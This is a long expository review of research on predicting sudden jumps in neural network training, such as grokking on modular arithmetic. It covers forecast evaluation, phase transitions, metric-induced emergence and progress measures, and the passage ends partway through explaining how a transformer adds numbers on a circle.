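# Predicting sudden changes in neural network training, and the lack of a general theory of criticality

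## What sudden changes in training are, and what it means to predict one

A sudden change in training is a short period in which some measure of a neural network's behaviour moves sharply to a new level after being flat or nearly flat for a long time. The flat period is called the plateau, and the sharp move is called the jump. Jumps occur both in networks small enough to train on a laptop and in language models, and the usual record of a training run often shows little sign that one is coming. Researchers have proposed several ways to predict when a jump will come, some based on quantities measured inside the network, some on the training settings, and some on theories borrowed from physics.

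### How a network is trained

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start at random values. At each training step a computer runs the network on some examples and works out the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answers a low probability. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This procedure is gradient descent, and the learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Many experiments on sudden changes also use weight decay, a small pull on every parameter towards zero, so that a large value survives only if the data keep pushing it up. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the weight decay, one step in the simplest version is

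θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)) − ηλθ(t).

Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the training data. They hold back another set, the test data (validation data in some papers), to check whether the network can handle examples it was not trained on. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A network generalises if it does well on the test data, but has overfitted, or memorised, when it does well only on the training data.

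The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It fixes the initial parameters, and often which examples are in the training set. Two runs that differ only in their seed are the closest this field has to two trials of the same experiment.

### Grokking and the modular addition task

In grokking, the best-studied kind of jump, a network fits its training data early and generalises to unseen data only much later, often abruptly. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table held the results of division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The network trained on half of the entries and had to supply the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated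 that 5 comes after 4.

Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly a million steps to get there. There was very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000, and test loss rose from about step 100 until then, so anyone watching the curves would have had good reason to stop the run. Power and colleagues chose this run's settings, including no weight decay, to highlight how late generalisation can begin. Delays in later work are mostly far shorter.

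The standard case for later research is the modular addition task in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network is given two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the size of the update for each parameter separately. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 1, so weight decay alone shrank every parameter by a thousandth at each step. Each step used the whole training set, so it was also one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Training lasted 40,000 epochs.

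Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. This pattern held across five random seeds. By the end, the network was adding numbers by rotating around a circle, an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered from its parameters. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), although the division network of Power and colleagues eventually grokked without weight decay.

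The length of the delay depends heavily on the settings. For the task of composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing each further percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. Compounded over those five points, the time grows by a factor of between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. The learning rate had to lie within a window of about one order of magnitude for the network to generalise at all. In the modular addition runs in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026), networks with a weight decay of 1 reached 99% test accuracy after 3,398 steps on average, and networks with a weight decay of 2 after about 1,528.

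Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers or neurons. Still, most of the controlled evidence comes from small arithmetic tasks, which are unusual in machine learning because the dataset is small and complete, the network passes over it thousands of times, and a perfect solution exists. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions from grokking apply to the training of large language models, which also undergo sudden changes.

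### Whether, when, what and how large

"Predicting a jump" can mean at least four things, and papers on the subject often conflate them. Seismologists had the same problem long ago. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* that predicting an earthquake, as seismologists use the term, means stating when it will strike, where, and with what magnitude, and that a claim missing any of these is different and weaker.

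**Whether a jump will occur.** Despite its title, *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is about predicting whether a run will generalise, not when. The researchers look for oscillations in the training loss during the first few hundred steps, as a sign that the run will generalise if it goes on long enough. No finite run can show that a jump will never occur, since a network that has shown nothing by step 10,000 may still jump at step 100,000. Notsawo and colleagues therefore chose a cutoff. They fitted a curve to many completed runs to estimate the usual time of generalisation for each training set size, and gave up on any run that had not generalised 1,000 steps after that time.

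**When it will occur.** A prediction can give the usual time for networks with a certain amount of data and weight decay, or the time for a single run, which varies even when every setting stays the same. For a weight decay of 1, Wang and colleagues report an average of 3,398 steps, with a spread of 361 steps between seeds. A formula that contains only the training settings can predict the average but not how individual runs differ from it.

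Predicting a sudden change can mean predicting what the network will be able to do afterwards. When a network is trained on modular addition, the researcher already knows this, having chosen the task. For a language model trained on general text, researchers have no list of the abilities it may acquire, and a signal that something is about to change does not show which ability will appear.

**How large the change will be.** In the arithmetic tasks, this is also known in advance, because test accuracy starts low and can't exceed 100%. Experiments on these tasks therefore test predictions of whether and when a change will happen, but hardly test predictions of its content or size.

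Whether a forecast needs to include a date depends on its use. Notsawo and colleagues wanted to save computing time. Grokking appears only under some training settings, and the search for them is slow, so an early forecast lets researchers stop runs that are unlikely to succeed. A yes or no is enough for this. AI safety researchers are mainly interested in timing. Developers test a model at checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, but Barez and colleagues point out that these tests give limited assurance about the finished model if a little more training can bring a new ability. If developers knew when the change would come, they could test more often around that time, or pause and change the training data beforehand. The two uses also tolerate different mistakes. A false alarm in safety testing leads to an unnecessary round of tests, whereas wrongly stopping a run loses a good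 network.

### What a forecast in advance has to contain

A forecast in advance is a prediction fixed before the jump, using nothing measured at or after it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) explains in unusual detail how to score one. It is an unreviewed, single-author preprint with experiments on small models, but its scoring rules can be judged separately from its results. Most of these rules have close parallels in seismology.

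The jump itself needs a definition that leaves no room for interpretation afterwards. Wang and colleagues define it as the first step at which test accuracy passes 99%. Notsawo and colleagues record the steps at which test accuracy first rises above zero and first reaches 100%, which can be far apart. Howe at first dated the jump to the moment when a run reached half of its eventual maximum, but dropped this rule after a stray late value distorted the date. The rule also had a more basic problem, because a run's maximum is known only when the run is over. An absolute threshold avoids both problems.

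In Howe's scheme, the forecaster sees the record of the run only up to the present step and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of training steps between that alarm and the jump. An alarm after the jump scores nothing, and raising no alarm before a jump counts as a miss. Lead time needs to be reported separately because a rule can do very well on other scores without giving useful warning. In one of Howe's experiments, on 30 small transformers that jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a simple threshold on the training loss ranked the runs almost perfectly from earliest to latest jump (a rank correlation of 0.977), but its median lead time was 50 steps. Howe calls this a nowcast because the jump had already begun and was making the loss fall.

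A forecast also needs a stated margin of error. "The jump will come at about step 7,000" is too vague to test because it doesn't say how large an error "about" allows. The usual remedy is an interval with a stated probability, which later runs can check. Of the intervals issued at 90%, roughly nine in ten should contain the jump. Very wide intervals pass this check easily, so their width matters as much as their coverage and should be compared with what a simple baseline would achieve. For the runs of Wang and colleagues with a weight decay of 1, a baseline that ignored the network and always answered "step 3,400" would usually miss by only a few hundred steps. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar comparison in earthquake research, where a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature* as a forecaster of where aftershocks fall, did no better than a logistic regression with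 two.

False alarms are easy to leave out of an evaluation because counting them requires runs with no sudden change. Any signal can give earlier warnings if its alarm threshold is lowered, but at the risk of more false alarms. Wang and colleagues report this trade-off for their own signal, which they tested on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. With a low threshold, the signal triggered an alarm in all five grokking runs, with a median lead time of 1,774 steps, but also in eleven of the other twelve. With a threshold four times as high, there were only three false alarms, but the signal detected only two of the five grokking runs.

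The type of comparison run also matters. Howe separates runs that would have jumped with more training from runs that have settled into the wrong solution, and adds a third kind that the researcher deliberately sets up not to jump, for example by removing from the training data the pattern on which the ability depends. An alarm on a run that would have jumped with more training is hardly a mistake. Howe also asks for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and at least five non-jumping runs on each side of any split of the data. Five runs are too few to establish that rate, because a signal with a 45% false-alarm rate would still give no alarms on all five about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 non-jumping runs with no alarms.

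Ecologists and climate scientists, who look for warnings of collapsing reefs and shifting climates, have learned that a warning signal must also be tested on systems that don't undergo a transition. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) examines the practice of testing a signal on historical cases chosen because they ended in collapse. This selection inflates the false positive rate, because some systems change state by chance and their records can look like warnings in retrospect. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) identified whole classes of systems that always show the standard signals but never undergo a transition. Researchers who work with small networks have far less excuse than ecologists for skipping this comparison, since they can train more networks, including ones in which the sudden change never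 happens.

The last requirement is to test the signal on runs that were not used to choose it or its thresholds. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of test. In a retrospective test, the modeller already knows the outcomes. In a pseudo-prospective test, the modeller calibrates on data up to some date and forecasts what came after, but those outcomes are already recorded and can influence the modeller's choices. In a prospective test, which seismologists treat as the gold standard, the modeller issues the forecast before the events happen. Howe's equivalent for networks is to freeze every constant in a public, time-stamped record, then train new runs and score them once.

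A measure found to have moved early, by someone who already knows when the jump came, is a much weaker thing. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) provides a clear example. It covers 13 runs on SCAN, a language task in which a network turns simple commands into sequences of actions, at five learning rates. Twelve runs grokked, and in eleven of them a geometric quantity called the commutator defect spiked beforehand. The lead time Δt fitted the formula

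Δt = 0.149 × t_grok^1.18

with an R² of 0.99, meaning that the formula accounted for 99% of the variation. But t_grok is the step at which the network grokked, the very thing that a forecaster wants to know, and it stands on the right-hand side. At the fastest learning rate the spike came around step 800 and the jump around step 1,700; at the slowest, the spike came around step 3,000 and the jump around step 115,000. A modest difference in the time of the spike thus goes with an enormous difference in the time of the jump. The formula even breaks down at the slow end, where it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, longer than the whole run up to the jump. A forecaster would also know the learning rate and might build a usable rule from it, though that rule would need its own test on new runs, and with only one run out of thirteen that failed to grok there was almost nothing on which a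 false alarm could have shown up. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective in this sense.

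## When a jump counts as a phase transition

Papers on sudden changes in training often call them phase transitions. Barez and colleagues use the phrase for any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, whether or not it is discontinuous. Physicists use it more narrowly, and the difference matters for prediction. They have a good deal of theory about where a transition in their sense should occur and how it should sharpen as the system grows. Some jumps, however, come only from how researchers score a network's answers. These disappear under a different score, and researchers can forecast them by extending a smooth curve.

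### Phases and transitions in physics

A phase is a range of conditions over which a system's large-scale behaviour stays qualitatively the same. Liquid water and ice are different phases. A control parameter is a quantity whose change takes the system from one phase to another, such as temperature when water freezes. An order parameter is a quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases, such as density for water and ice. For iron, physicists use magnetisation, which is zero above about 770 °C and appears as the metal cools below that.

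Freezing is a first-order transition, in which two states coexist and the system switches discontinuously between them. Ice can float in water at 0 °C, but no part of the mixture has a density halfway between the two. Iron becomes magnetic through a continuous transition, in which its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump and fluctuations become very large close to the critical temperature.

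The usual picture of a first-order transition is a landscape with two valleys, one for each phase. Height in this landscape is free energy, a combination of energy and disorder, and a system left alone for long enough ends up in the deeper valley. As the temperature changes, one valley rises and the other sinks, so the lowest point jumps from one valley to the other even though the landscape changes smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sketches the same picture for training, with one valley for memorising and another for generalising.

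A system can stay in the higher valley for a long time because leaving requires crossing a ridge. Physicists call such a state metastable. Very pure water, for example, can remain liquid well below 0 °C until a small ice crystal forms by chance, and then it freezes quickly. Ice melts at about 0 °C, so the temperature of the change depends on whether the water is being cooled or heated. Physicists call this dependence hysteresis.

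Whether a transition is first-order or continuous also affects how easily a learning algorithm crosses it. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) analyses a model in which units interact in groups of p and an algorithm must recover a hidden pattern. With p = 2, the transition is continuous. Beyond it, the state that holds no information about the pattern is unstable, so the algorithm can recover the pattern from any starting point. With p of 3 or more, the transition is first-order, and the uninformed state can remain stable alongside the solution. An algorithm that starts at random can then get stuck in what physicists call a hard phase, which would appear as a plateau on a training curve.

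### How a true transition sharpens with size

Strictly speaking, phase transitions exist only in infinitely large systems. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which presents a theory of how transformers learn to copy earlier parts of their input, explains that measurable quantities in a finite system typically vary smoothly with the control parameter. A break in the curve appears only in the limit of infinite size. The smoothing is too small to notice in a glass of water, which holds about 10²⁵ molecules, but it can be considerable in a small network, where one steep curve cannot show whether there would be a true transition at infinite size.

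Physicists deal with this by comparing systems of several sizes, a method known as finite-size scaling. Leaving out a correction that fades as the system grows, the formula that Zhao gives is

A_s(λ) ≈ F((λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν)).

Here s is the size of the system, λ is the control parameter, λ_c is its critical value, and A_s(λ) is the order parameter measured at size s. The exponent ν and the function F are the same for all sizes. When λ equals λ_c, the expression inside F is zero for every size, so the curves for different sizes all cross at that point. Away from λ_c, the magnitude of that expression grows with s, so the order parameter rises over a narrower range of λ in larger systems. The width of that range is proportional to s^(−1/ν). If ν is 2, a system 100 times larger has a transition ten times narrower.

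Plotting every curve against the rescaled distance (λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν) tests the formula. If it holds, the curves coincide, which physicists call data collapse. A jump that stays equally wide at every size is a crossover, a smooth change between two regimes, even if it looks steep.

### What the terms could stand for in training

Training has obvious candidates for a control parameter. *Phase Transitions in Attention* uses the amount of training data as the central one, though input length, vocabulary size and noise level also move the boundaries between phases. Weight decay is another natural choice. Final test accuracy could serve as an order parameter, but Zhao argues that the order parameter should track a mechanism inside the network, because accuracy can change sharply for reasons unrelated to any such mechanism.

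System size is harder to define. It could be the number of parameters, the number of examples or, in modular addition, the modulus. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) treats the modulus as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Raising the modulus from 59 to 97 enlarges the table from 3,481 pairs to 9,409. Unlike using a larger piece of the same iron, it also changes the task, because the network has to choose among 97 answers instead of 59.

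The number of training steps is not ordinarily a control parameter. A physicist sets the temperature, waits for the system to settle, measures the order parameter and moves on to the next temperature. A researcher can't let a network settle at step 5,000, because waiting means taking more steps. Time can stand in for a control parameter if a setting such as the learning rate changes slowly on a schedule. In a typical grokking run, however, the researcher fixes the data, learning rate and weight decay at the start, and the network moves towards a state that those settings already favour. The jump may then be a relaxation, meaning the system's delayed arrival in that state. Similarly, water in a freezer at −10 °C may stay liquid for an hour before it freezes, and knowing that the phase transition is at 0 °C isn't enough to predict when the ice will form.

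A phase boundary in data size or weight decay therefore affects whether a network will eventually generalise, and the time of the jump depends on how fast the network relaxes. If a system escapes from a metastable state by a rare chance event that is equally likely at every moment, the standard deviation of the waiting times is as large as their mean. In the modular addition runs of Wang and colleagues, the spread between seeds was only about 11% of the mean. That is much too regular for pure chance escape and fits a steady drift better, which suggests that the time of the jump may be predictable.

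Truong and colleagues provide experimental evidence for relaxation in a preprint on small networks. When they let training run freely, networks with a given modulus and weight decay grokked at almost the same weight norm (the overall size of a network's parameters), within 1% to 2% across different amounts of training data. They then rescaled the parameters after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level between 0.85 and 1.15 times that value. The networks grokked at every level, though the time to grok varied about nineteenfold across the range. The norm therefore affected how fast the networks grokked, but it was not a threshold they had to cross.

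In this experiment, the delay before grokking at a high norm can exceed the planned number of training steps, so the network seems unable to grok. A plot of the share of runs that grok against the norm would show a sharp but misleading boundary, which would move if the runs were longer.

### Jumps that come from the metric

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models got larger. Small models failed at a task almost completely, and models above a certain size succeeded. Wei and colleagues named these emergent abilities in 2022. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Their argument is about models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to one model at successive steps of training.

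A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. The exact-match metric is 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If each token is independently right with probability p, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, the two measures behave as follows.

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match accuracy | Expected number of wrong tokens |
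|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter across the table, while exact-match accuracy rises from 11% to 90%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in 1,024 right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

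Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family of language models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With a larger test set, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. They also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that over 92% of them appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit when the right option is the most probable one, even by a small margin.

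A change of metric can also make smooth improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error lay below a fixed cutoff, an ability seemed to emerge suddenly.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a more natural case. On a new benchmark of multi-step questions, 19 models scored near zero below a certain amount of training computation and much higher above it. In one set of questions the last step was a simple division, which is not an ability limited to large models. The proposed explanation is that errors accumulate over the steps, so a model must be reliable at each step before its final answers are often right. For such a jump, a forecaster who recorded the accuracy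 of each step would have a smooth curve to extrapolate.

### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some published cases of emergent abilities in language models were illusory, not that such abilities are impossible. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counters that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, still show discontinuities. It also objects to the statistic used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the square root of the median squared step between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 and a median squared step of 100, so the statistic is 85/10 = 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, although the last step, from 20% to 90%, is plainly a jump.

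*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) raises another objection, arguing that the choice of metric also involves what counts as mastering a task. Someone who gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right still has the wrong answer. Partial credit is good for spotting progress, but exact match may be closer to what a user or safety tester cares about.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models and plotted test performance against pretraining loss, the loss on general text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at the guessing level of 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, showed the same threshold and gradual climb.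 The curve therefore bends under both metrics, and the bend looks more like a continuous transition than a first-order one.

Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make emergent abilities disappear in another family of models. Its curve bent at the same threshold, but the score had already been improving before that point. Du and colleagues warn that such an improvement need not mean better performance on the task. The score can improve smoothly just because a model becomes less sure of its guesses. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that spreads its probability evenly over the four scores 0.75, even though both are right one time in four.

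*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs with different random seeds. When small networks were tested on adding longer numbers than they had trained on, the runs fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers. Exact-match scoring could have created these clusters by splitting a single broad group in two, but they remained under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer.

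Grokking is an especially clear case because the answer in modular addition is a single symbol, so L is 1 and errors cannot compound across symbols. Test loss also has no threshold, since it varies continuously with the probability of the right answer. If the network had been improving steadily while accuracy stayed flat, test loss would have fallen. In the division network of Power and colleagues, it rose for most of the accuracy plateau. Barez and colleagues describe the typical pattern as a long plateau in test loss followed by a sharp drop.

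How sharp such a drop looks still depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. In the run reported by Power and colleagues, test accuracy rose between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. This interval takes up only the last sixth of the plot on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, but nine tenths of it on a linear axis.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the network. The simultaneity makes an artefact of any one metric unlikely, but it does not establish a phase transition in the strict sense, because all the measures describe the same model at the same moment and would move together in any rapid change. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness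 of emergent abilities as contested. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that nobody yet knows in general which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change of mechanism.

### Gradual parts and a sharp total

A jump can appear under every metric even when no single part of the network changes abruptly. Barez and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2024) on attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In controlled settings, many heads gradually learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed it before. Their contributions were largely additive, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in the model's behaviour.

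For example, suppose a network chooses among 113 answers, and ten components each add to the right answer's score. Each contribution grows steadily from 0 to 1, while the wrong answers' scores stay at 0. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. As the right answer's total score rises from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8, its probability rises from 0.9% to 6%, 33%, 78% and 96%. Most of the increase occurs between scores of 2 and 6, even though every component keeps growing at the same rate.

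The loss in this example starts falling immediately, from 4.7 to 2.8 and then to 1.1, so it gives plenty of warning. Test loss in grokking gives no such warning, because the parts of the network that have memorised the training data push towards wrong answers on the test data. A jump made of gradual contributions is easier to predict if the contributions can be measured separately, but looking for a single component that caused it would be futile.

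Abrupt changes can also add up to a smooth loss curve, so a smooth curve is no evidence that every part of the model's learning is smooth. Michaud and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that a language model learns many small skills, each of them abruptly. Because the skills appear in the data with different frequencies, the model learns them at different times, and the average loss falls smoothly.

### Tests that tell the cases apart

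Changing the metric is the easiest test, since it needs only the stored outputs of existing models. Zhao also recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the easy half of a test and rises from 20% to 40% on the hard half, the overall score stays at 50% and shows neither change. Researchers should also remove any worked examples from the prompt, because a model may be learning the task from them.

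The next step is to **vary the size** of the system and train several networks at each size. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026), a preprint on modular addition, treats the modulus as the system size and computes an order parameter from the network's internal representations. For each modulus, it plots a statistic that describes how the order parameter is distributed across runs. The curves for different moduli crossed at a common boundary, as finite-size scaling requires. The size of the fluctuations was also strong evidence against a smooth crossover. These results are among the better evidence that grokking is connected with a phase transition in the strict sense, but they come from a single task, and the preprint leaves open whether the transition is first-order or continuous.

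Other attempts are less conclusive. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) covers networks with 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters, but tests only three values of weight decay at each size, which the preprint describes as too few for a data collapse. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) claims a continuous transition in the connections between neurons early in training, with a peak in the fluctuations. But the effect fades in larger models, whereas a true transition should sharpen. The control parameter is also training time.

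One test for a first-order transition is to look for **two coexisting states**. Near the boundary, runs with identical settings should split into two groups, with few runs in between. The runs must be long enough, because stopping when only some networks have jumped also produces two groups. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, one statistic showed signs of a first-order transition at the largest sizes, but the runs did not split into the two separate groups that coexistence requires.

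**Reversing the control parameter** reveals hysteresis. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes close to this test by varying a penalty on large parameters, similar to weight decay. When the penalty is strong enough, a two-layer network collapses to a useless state with all its parameters at zero. The paper compares networks that started with the parameters learned at the previous penalty strength with networks that started afresh at each strength. The fresh networks collapsed at a weaker penalty, and near the boundary some of them found the accurate solution while others collapsed. A first-order transition would produce both results. A full test would raise the penalty past the boundary and then lower it again on the same network.

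A jump that comes only from the metric cannot show hysteresis, because p^L depends on the present value of p, not on how the network got there. The natural way to reverse grokking is to take a network that already generalises and continue training it on much less data. "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" reports that such networks can stop generalising, and calls this "ungrokking". It would show hysteresis only if these networks kept generalising on training sets too small for new networks to generalise from.

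## Progress measures built from knowledge of the solution

A network can change a great deal internally while its test accuracy stays flat. A progress measure tracks this hidden change. It changes smoothly before test accuracy jumps and is causally linked to that jump. The best-known progress measures come from tasks whose solution researchers already understand, either because they worked out in theory what training would do or because they reverse-engineered a trained network.

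### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea with a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of n random values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the values at k fixed positions. The network has to learn those positions from the strings and their labels.

Finding only some of the relevant inputs does not improve accuracy. If the correct answer is the product of inputs 1, 2 and 3, a network that multiplies only inputs 1 and 2 is right when input 3 is +1, which is half the time. This is no better than chance, so its accuracy does not reflect that it has found two of the three inputs.

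With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. Twenty examples would usually rule out all but the right one, so the difficulty is computational rather than a lack of data. Methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, such as gradient descent, need a number of averages that grows at least in proportion to n^k.

Even so, ordinary networks solve the task. Barak and colleagues tried 15 network designs on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 values, with k from 2 to 4. Every combination solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its random trials at one or more learning rates. In most runs, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply. Each step used new random examples, so the network had nothing to memorise, and training and test loss plateaued together. When Barak and colleagues instead reused a small fixed set of examples and added weight decay, the networks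 memorised the examples first and grokked later.

The plateau did not appear in two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons, each of which output the kth power of its input. The error in these networks fell steadily from the start, so whether there is a jump to predict depends on the network as well as the task.

On these small tasks, the training time t_c stayed below a bound of the form

t_c ≤ c × n^(αk),

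where c and α are small constants that depend on the network design. If α were 1, doubling the length of the input would multiply this bound by 4 for k = 2 and by 16 for k = 4. For longer inputs the exponent gets worse, so a forecaster who extrapolated from short inputs would expect the jump too early.

Barak and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that gradient descent wanders at random during the plateau until it happens on the right inputs. If it did, the jump would be unpredictable and some runs would succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Runs that started from the same initial parameters also took similar times, even when they were given different random examples. The initial parameters therefore contain much of the information about when a run will jump, though nobody can read it off the loss.

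### How a small signal grows while the loss is flat

From the first training step, the gradient contains a faint signal about which inputs matter. Consider a neuron that sums n inputs, each with weight 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the label is y = x₁x₂, so only inputs 1 and 2 matter, and the loss is minus the label times the neuron's output. A training step then changes the weight on input i in proportion to the average of y × x_i over the examples on which the neuron is active.

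For input 1, y × x₁ = x₁²x₂ = x₂. The neuron is active when most inputs are +1, so on those examples x₂ is +1 somewhat more often than −1, and the average of y × x₁ is positive. For the irrelevant input 3, y × x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, which is almost evenly balanced between +1 and −1. With 51 inputs, the average is about 0.056 for each relevant input and −0.001 for each irrelevant one. The first step therefore moves the two relevant weights about 49 times as far as the others, so the gradient identifies the relevant inputs even though a single neuron can't compute a parity.

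Barak and colleagues call this difference in the gradient a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks quickly as the number of relevant inputs, k, grows, because the average for a relevant input involves the product of the other k − 1. It is proportional to n^(−(k−1)/2). An average over m random examples has an error of about 1/√m, so detecting the gap takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Leaving out constants, that is 50 examples for n = 50 and k = 2, but 125,000 for k = 4. A network trained on a huge batch can pick out the right inputs in one step. With small batches, it needs many steps, over which the random errors largely cancel while the signal adds up.

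Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns the task in this way, but the proof assumes very large batches and specially chosen initial parameters. In their experiments, networks also learned the task with ordinary initial parameters and with batches of a single example.

To explain why the growth stays invisible for so long, they analysed a simpler network. It divides the inputs into k groups, each with one relevant input, computes a weighted sum within each group, and multiplies the sums together. The gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so the weights speed up one another's growth. If they all start at 1 and have the common value v, then

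dv/dt = v^(k−1).

For k = 3 the solution is v = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The irrelevant weights stay at 1. With 10,000 inputs in each group, the irrelevant inputs add random noise of about 100 to each sum, and accuracy doesn't improve until v is comparable to that noise. The equations give the following values.

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
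| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 50.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 65.9% |
| 0.995 | 200 | 93.5% |

The relevant weights grow tenfold before accuracy changes by a tenth of a percentage point. Barak and colleagues proved more generally that, for k of 3 or more, the share of training time the network spends with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

In ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose gradually during the plateau and behaved differently in a network trained on pure noise. Computing it doesn't require knowing which inputs matter, but they chose it because of the analysis of this task, in which the change in the weights is an approximate copy of the initial gradient.

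### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a transformer that had already grokked modular addition, because they had no theory to predict what it would learn. The network adds a and b modulo 113 using a few whole numbers k, called the key frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main run. Each frequency corresponds to an angle w = 2πk/113. The computation has three steps.

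First, the network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle after a or b rotations by the angle w.

Second, it combines the two points with the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

This gives the position on the circle after a + b turns, so the network has added the numbers by adding angles.

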